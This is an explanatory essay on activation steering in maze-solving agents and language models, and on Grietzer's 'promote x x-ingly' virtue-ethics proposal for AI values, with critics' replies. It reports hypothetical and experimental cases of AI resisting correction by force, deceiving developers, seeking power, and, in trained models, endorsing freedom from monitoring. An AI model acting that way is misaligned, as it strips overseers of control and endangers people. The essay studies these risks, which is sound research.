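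The reader argued that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over a more intelligent agent, because nobody could predict what complicated plan it would make from a false belief. The team agreed that this kind of retargeting was probably impractical for very advanced AI, but they were more interested in learning how training produces motivations.

Other readers doubted that much could be learned about stronger agents from such a small network. One predicted that a more capable learning algorithm, or slightly more varied training, would produce a mouse that almost always found the cheese. Turner answered that the network was already strong enough for its training task, since a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time. But the project did not include the experiment that readers proposed with a different algorithm, DreamerV3. Some agents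 also seem to work quite differently. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes research by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues on an agent that plans far ahead through a form of search. The maze paper suggests that policy networks in general may pursue several context-dependent goals, but this goes well beyond its evidence.

### From mice to language models

The maze results helped make activation steering popular, though the team did not invent it. Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022. Turner saw early how widely the method might apply. In early 2023, after the cheese vector had worked in a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% chance that similar edits could quickly change a language model's values. The estimate fell to 35% when other maze vectors failed and rose to 65% after further results.

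The procedure is much the same for a language model. A researcher might run the model on text that invites a kind reply and text that invites an unkind one, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference to the model's activations as it writes something new. Turner and colleagues published results for GPT-2-XL in May 2023, and work on Llama 2 followed in January 2024. Later that year, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot whose altered activations made it bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every conversation.

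By 2025 researchers were also using the method to study a model's character. A group at Anthropic computed "persona vectors" for traits such as flattery and used them to detect and limit unwanted changes during training. But in AxBench, a 2025 comparison led by researchers at Stanford, written instructions steered language models better than any of the methods that edit activations. Editing activations is still useful for experiments, since it lets researchers test what a set of activations does.

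A later master's project at the University of Cape Town studied game-playing agents with several targets. In its game, Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in order, opening locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and found no equivalent of the dedicated cheese channels. Instead, the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths.

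They then put the objects in the four arms of a maze without locks. Without intervention, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of trials. Steering toward or away from particular objects, as the cheese team had done, was much less effective.

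The explanation seems to be that negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. After the agent collects an object, the values around it rise to nearly zero. Raising all the activations at once therefore resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. They could not fully explain why lowering the activations led to the red key, and most of their results come from one stage of one network's training. Still, the cheese channels of 2023 may have been tidy partly because the mouse only ever had one thing to find.

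## AI agents guided by practices instead of goals

In 2023, the year the team published its maze experiments, Grietzer began to argue that a well-designed AI agent would not be organised around goals. Grietzer was challenging the picture of agency behind the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. The thesis holds that an agent can combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. If so, intelligence will not give an AI good values, and its designers have to supply the right goal. Grietzer doubts that a rational agent needs a final goal, but does not claim that intelligence makes agents good.

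### From the 2023 post to the 2026 essay

Grietzer (2023), in *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, proposed giving AI agents values of the form "promote x x-ingly", such as promoting peace peacefully or science scientifically. Someone who values peace this way wants more of it but will not start a war to get it. The idea draws on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts good character ahead of rules or results. Grietzer called such values "praxis-based" and described each one as a shard, one influence among several in an agent that keeps learning by reinforcement. The maze network offers some evidence that an agent can have several context-dependent goals, but no evidence that a shard can take the form "promote x x-ingly".

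A draft called "On Eudaimonia and Optimization" came next. It connects the formula to eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for active, rational flourishing. Grietzer summarises the draft on the Manifund page *Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*. On 18 February 2026, The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published a much longer essay, *After Orthogonality*, which opens with the claim that "rational people don't have goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't have goals".

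The essay keeps the formula and the decision rule from 2023, but the rule now describes a whole agent instead of one shard. Grietzer now calls this way of deliberating eudaimonic rationality. The essay also adds a general theory of practices and an argument that nobody can turn human flourishing into a goal for a machine to maximise. The 2023 post made its main claim only for agents at or below the human level, while the essay covers any sufficiently adaptable AI agent, except possibly a "god-like" one that could simulate whole civilisations.

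### Good mathematics

Grietzer uses "practice" to mean a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that develops and promotes itself. Friendship, art and athletics are examples, but *After Orthogonality* works out the example of mathematics in detail, using the mathematician Terence Tao's description of it. Tao lists many separate qualities of good mathematics, such as elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. He observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the others, and that the best work belongs to a larger story that keeps producing good mathematics.

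Grietzer thinks there is no clear answer to whether a mathematician does good work for its own sake or to bring about more good work later, since a theorem that opens up a field is excellent partly because of what it leads to. Similarly, part of what makes a tiger healthy is that it will probably still be a healthy tiger in five minutes. That can't be the full definition, since the same holds for a healthy human.

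This leads to the material efficacy condition, which requires that acting well by a practice's standard reliably brings about more such action later. In 2023 Grietzer asked only that better actions typically lead to more good actions. The stricter 2026 version requires the best actions within the practice to also be roughly the most effective at producing more excellence. It has to hold only in ordinary circumstances. It would fail, for example, if a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematics on condition that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, because the most useful piece of mathematics would then be a very poor one.

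The condition rules out reckless driving, for instance, which tends to end in a crash and so is a bad way to bring about more reckless driving. But the condition cannot pick out good practices by itself, because Grietzer accepts that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves.

Grietzer also uses practices to explain how people reason about what they value. When physicists defend quantum physics by pointing to its applications, they don't mean that its applications are all that make it valuable. Grietzer takes its usefulness to so many other pursuits as evidence that it is a valuable part of a larger whole. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, tends instead to treat anything that reliably produces other goods as only a means to them.

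### The type mismatch

Grietzer thinks a consequentialist AI told to maximise human flourishing would fail because of a "type mismatch", a term that recalls the error that occurs when a program is given a word where it needs a number. People flourish partly by acting and deliberating in certain ways, but a maximiser would treat flourishing as an amount of something to produce by whatever means work.

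To illustrate what could go wrong, Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's paper *On Fraud* for the claim that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably resort to fraud and propaganda. In a healthy science, researchers try to influence the field by submitting good research, and the field then selects what to build on, so no single scientist's theory of where the field should go has to be right. Grietzer thinks people manage to cooperate on science because they promote it only in scientific ways.

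A sophisticated consequentialist could accept all this and follow the norms of science as the best means to truth. Grietzer replies in The Gradient that the amount to be maximised often makes no sense outside the practice. For example, if Aristotle's achievements are among the greatest in philosophy, a machine maximising philosophical achievement would have to decide whether to fill the universe with separate re-enactments of ancient Greek thought, and whether repeats should count for less. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher deciding what to write next never has to face them. This is a good objection to maximising a total across possible worlds, but a weaker one to an agent having modest, local goals.

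### The decision rule

The rule gives each possible action a an "x-ness" rating, which measures how honest it is, for example, if x is honesty. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected total x-ness of later actions)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is tighter. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3.

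| Action | f: honesty now | g: honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest act | 9 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| A slightly less honest act that greatly helps future honesty | 8.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| A lie with the largest future payoff | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent chooses the slightly less honest act, whereas an agent that only maximised future honesty would choose the lie. g can never exceed 3, so no future benefit can make up for a loss of more than 3 points of honesty now.

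But the rule allows some lies. A small lie that scored 7 + 3 = 10 would beat an honest act that scored 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. How much dishonesty the agent tolerates depends on the limits, and Grietzer does not say how to set them. The basic rule also counts only the agent's own later actions, although Grietzer describes a commitment to kindness as promoting it "in oneself and others". In a footnote in both the post and the essay, Grietzer suggests a third term for other agents' actions.

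### Corrigibility and transparency

The practical aim is to give early advanced AIs values that make further alignment work easier. One such value is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct, change or shut it down. Grietzer argues that corrigibility goes wrong as a goal, because an AI that tried to maximise its corrigible behaviour over its lifetime would have a reason to stop people from ever making it less corrigible, by force if necessary. In a stranger case, an AI has to trade off several such values when it deals with humans, so it kills them all and replaces them with beings that require no trade-offs.

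Rules have a different weakness. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* mentions a widespread suspicion that an advanced AI would find ways around prohibitions such as "never lie", or remove them. Even an AI that never lies can be far from transparent if it stays silent about whatever matters.

Treating transparency as a practice would give the AI something to pursue as well as something to avoid. The AI would try to be open now and to become more open, but it would not deceive its developers even if it expected the deception to make it more transparent later. Likewise, a corrigible AI would not resist a change that would make it less corrigible, because resisting scores very low on f, and g is too tightly limited to outweigh that. Grietzer's solution therefore depends on the limits as much as on the idea of a practice.

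### Why such values might survive training

Training constantly reshapes an agent's values, and Grietzer thinks values of the form "promote x x-ingly" have an advantage under this pressure. If an honest action succeeds, reinforcement strengthens the tendency to act honestly, which the agent already wanted. An agent that pursues a goal by any means risks strengthening other tendencies. Grietzer's example is a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and raises the police's budget whenever they report finding an enemy of democracy. The police may then grow powerful enough to distort the government's aims. Alignment researchers worry that a subroutine inside an AI could similarly begin as a means to the goal and then take over. Under a practice, the same standard applies to the subroutines. In Grietzer's example, democratic methods would have to govern the police as well.

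The argument assumes that honest actions succeed. If the people who score an AI's answers prefer flattery, the same process will strengthen flattery. The appendix to *After Orthogonality* addresses this by listing four conditions that a property x must meet. It describes hypothetical training that rewards x-ness, caps the total reward, and uses ratings that would probably come from a language model.

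1. The rating must pick out a natural enough category that rewarding some honest actions makes the agent honest in situations it has not met before.
2. Acting well must build up the resources for acting well later. A person who dreams of great theatre acting could become President of the United States first and use the fame to get parts. But someone who starts in a regional theatre and acts well will gain skills and a reputation that are less useful in general but about as useful for acting.
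3. The agent must always be able to get better at x and at any ability its developers need without sacrificing either. Even if the most effective engineering managers are ruthless, a nice one can keep improving by learning more techniques of nice management.
4. The trained model must be able to serve as the basis for a new rating system that human experts consider a better account of x, and the developers must be able to repeat this.

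The 2023 post had versions of the first two conditions, and one of its footnotes anticipated the third. The post's third condition was different: a shard must keep developing itself in competition with other shards. This was supposed to follow from the first two. The fourth condition is new and gives the developers a way to improve a crude first idea of honesty. But meeting the conditions would not show that training produces an agent that follows the rule. In 2023 Grietzer was "agnostic" about whether ordinary reinforcement would produce such an agent and thought it might take some special feature of human minds or the human world.

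### Where a practice ends

Grietzer raises a difficulty with the theory's main example. An AI devoted to promoting mathematics mathematically would try to influence the field only through excellent work. But mathematicians also take the bus to the office, and some might buy amphetamines, and it is unclear which of these activities count as doing mathematics. Similarly, an AI working on a proof might open a programming tool, search for papers or, in the extreme case, "harvest Earth for compute". The decision rule cannot determine which of these actions count, because it can compare actions only after each has been given a rating.

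Power is useful for nearly any purpose, so an agent that cares only about outcomes will tend to seek it. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether agents with virtues as their ultimate motives would also tend to seek power. Under Grietzer's rule, g gives the agent some reason to gather resources, and only a low score on f holds it back.

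Grietzer first proposes "support practices", which support another practice from outside and have their own ethical standards. A couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without being part of it. But a therapist AI on Mars could still strip the Earth for computing power to serve one Martian couple better. Grietzer concludes in The Gradient that virtues such as kindness and honesty are themselves practices, which apply to whatever else an agent does. The therapist AI would then have to gather its resources kindly and peacefully.

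That is a sensible answer, but it loses much of what made mathematics a promising model. Mathematicians stay on track mostly because of their subject matter, whereas kindness has no subject matter, and Grietzer accepts that an agent practicing it must rely more on the decision rule. Grietzer also leaves open how the virtues fit together, so an AI that could be kinder by being less honest gets little guidance.

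### Objections from readers

In 2023 a reader of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* called the formula "meaningless, or tautological" and asked for a formal definition. Grietzer pointed to the decision rule and to the requirement that x promote itself. The reader answered that a formal definition has to start from axioms or measurements, and that longer sentences would not remove the circularity. Grietzer has the stronger case, because once actions have been rated for honesty, whether honest actions lead to more honest actions is a factual question, and the answer could be no. But the reader is right that the rule does not define honesty. It assumes the rating already exists, and producing a good one may be the hardest part.

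A reader of the 2026 essay asked why human virtues should suit a machine. The reader argued that if machines are optimisers by nature, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty, and that if they have excellences of another kind, Grietzer should say what these are and why they would resemble ours. The reader added that imposing human standards on machines from outside resembles what Grietzer criticises in the consequentialist scientist. Grietzer does not seem to have replied. The essay suggests that humans and neural networks might arrive at similar forms of agency independently, but offers no evidence from networks. However, the proposal depends on whether training can instil these virtues and keep them stable, which an experiment could test, and not on machines having a nature of their own.

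### Byrnes on corrigibility

Steven Byrnes (2026) raises a more specific challenge in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, arguing that corrigibility probably has no precise definition that would be useful for alignment. An AI can avoid a shutdown by disabling the off switch or by talking people out of using it. Talking them out of it is objectionable only if the AI manipulates them instead of giving good advice, and Byrnes can find no principled way to distinguish the two.

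People normally draw it by asking whose free will an action ultimately came from, and they imagine free will as uncaused. But every human desire has causes, and an AI that understood them well would find this idea less and less useful. Byrnes considers several replacements. For instance, the AI could leave people's desires as they would have been if it had done nothing, but even plain facts can change what somebody wants. The AI could also be indifferent to what people end up believing, but then it would be bad at explaining difficult ideas to them.

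If Byrnes is right, corrigibility may fail the first of Grietzer's conditions, because the rating would not correspond to a natural category. Grietzer could answer that practices, like mathematics, refine their own standards without a definition. That would help less if the concept of manipulation becomes less coherent as the AI learns more about people. Honesty and transparency seem less vulnerable to this problem. As one of Byrnes's readers pointed out, describing deception requires only a false statement and the false belief it predictably causes. On Manifund, Grietzer is also more cautious about corrigibility, listing "transparency" but only "possibly 'corrigibility'" among the values the approach might help instil.

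Another reader suggested "promote x x-ingly" to Byrnes, who was "mildly skeptical" that an AI could do without preferences about outcomes, because people who achieve difficult things usually care a great deal about the result. Byrnes expected that whoever eventually solved the Riemann hypothesis would badly want either to know why it was true or to be famous. On this view, an AI would need to care about outcomes as well as how it acts, and Byrnes fears that the desire for outcomes would gradually override the other motive. For example, an AI that wanted to maximise pleasure but also respected social norms might slowly shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes holds the view about achievement tentatively and is writing about AI modelled on the brain, not about language models. The objection still applies to a central part of Grietzer's proposal, since Tao's mathematicians presumably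 want to solve particular problems as well as to do mathematics excellently.

### Experiments

The closest experimental evidence comes from Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026). In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, they trained language models on three sets of written principles. One described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, another an agent subordinate to humans, and the third a generally helpful and harmless assistant. For each set, a model criticised and revised answers according to the principles, and the researchers trained on the revised answers.

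The virtuous models did especially well at refusing to help with weapons, misinformation and other ordinary misuse. But the more of this training they received, the more they endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking resources or freedom from monitoring. The subordinate models showed the least of this behaviour but were the easiest to misuse.

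Del Pinal and colleagues did not test Grietzer's rule. Their virtuous agent values its autonomy and dignity, while Grietzer wants corrigibility to be one of the virtues. Their result still shows that training a model to be virtuous can make it less willing to accept control, so the developers' choice of virtues matters a great deal. The result may also be a warning about g, which gives an agent a reason to build its own abilities and resources.

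Grietzer's Manifund project is meant to supply more direct evidence. Grietzer planned to spend three to four months working out the theory, begin testing it, and turn the results into guidelines for the later stages of training language models. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan agreed to advise on decision theory as volunteers. The project received $20,000 in donations in about spring 2025, and Grietzer withdrew the money about two months later. Donations beyond $20,000 would have paid for a machine-learning engineer's time, but the project did not raise more.

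Gavin Leech, who had employed Grietzer on several projects at the research company Arb, explained the case for funding. Leech praised Grietzer's skill with experiments but thought the proposal contained so little machine learning that it would have been worrying from a stranger. Leech also called it an open question whether current AI systems could acquire such self-sustaining values.

The work has taken much longer than planned. Around December 2025, Grietzer reported progress on the theory and blamed the slow pace on other work. The next steps were to publish the theory and then design an experiment. *After Orthogonality* appeared two months later. In the summer of 2026, Grietzer wrote that experiments with the machine-learning researcher Joel Lehman were in progress. The project page listed no results as of November 2026.
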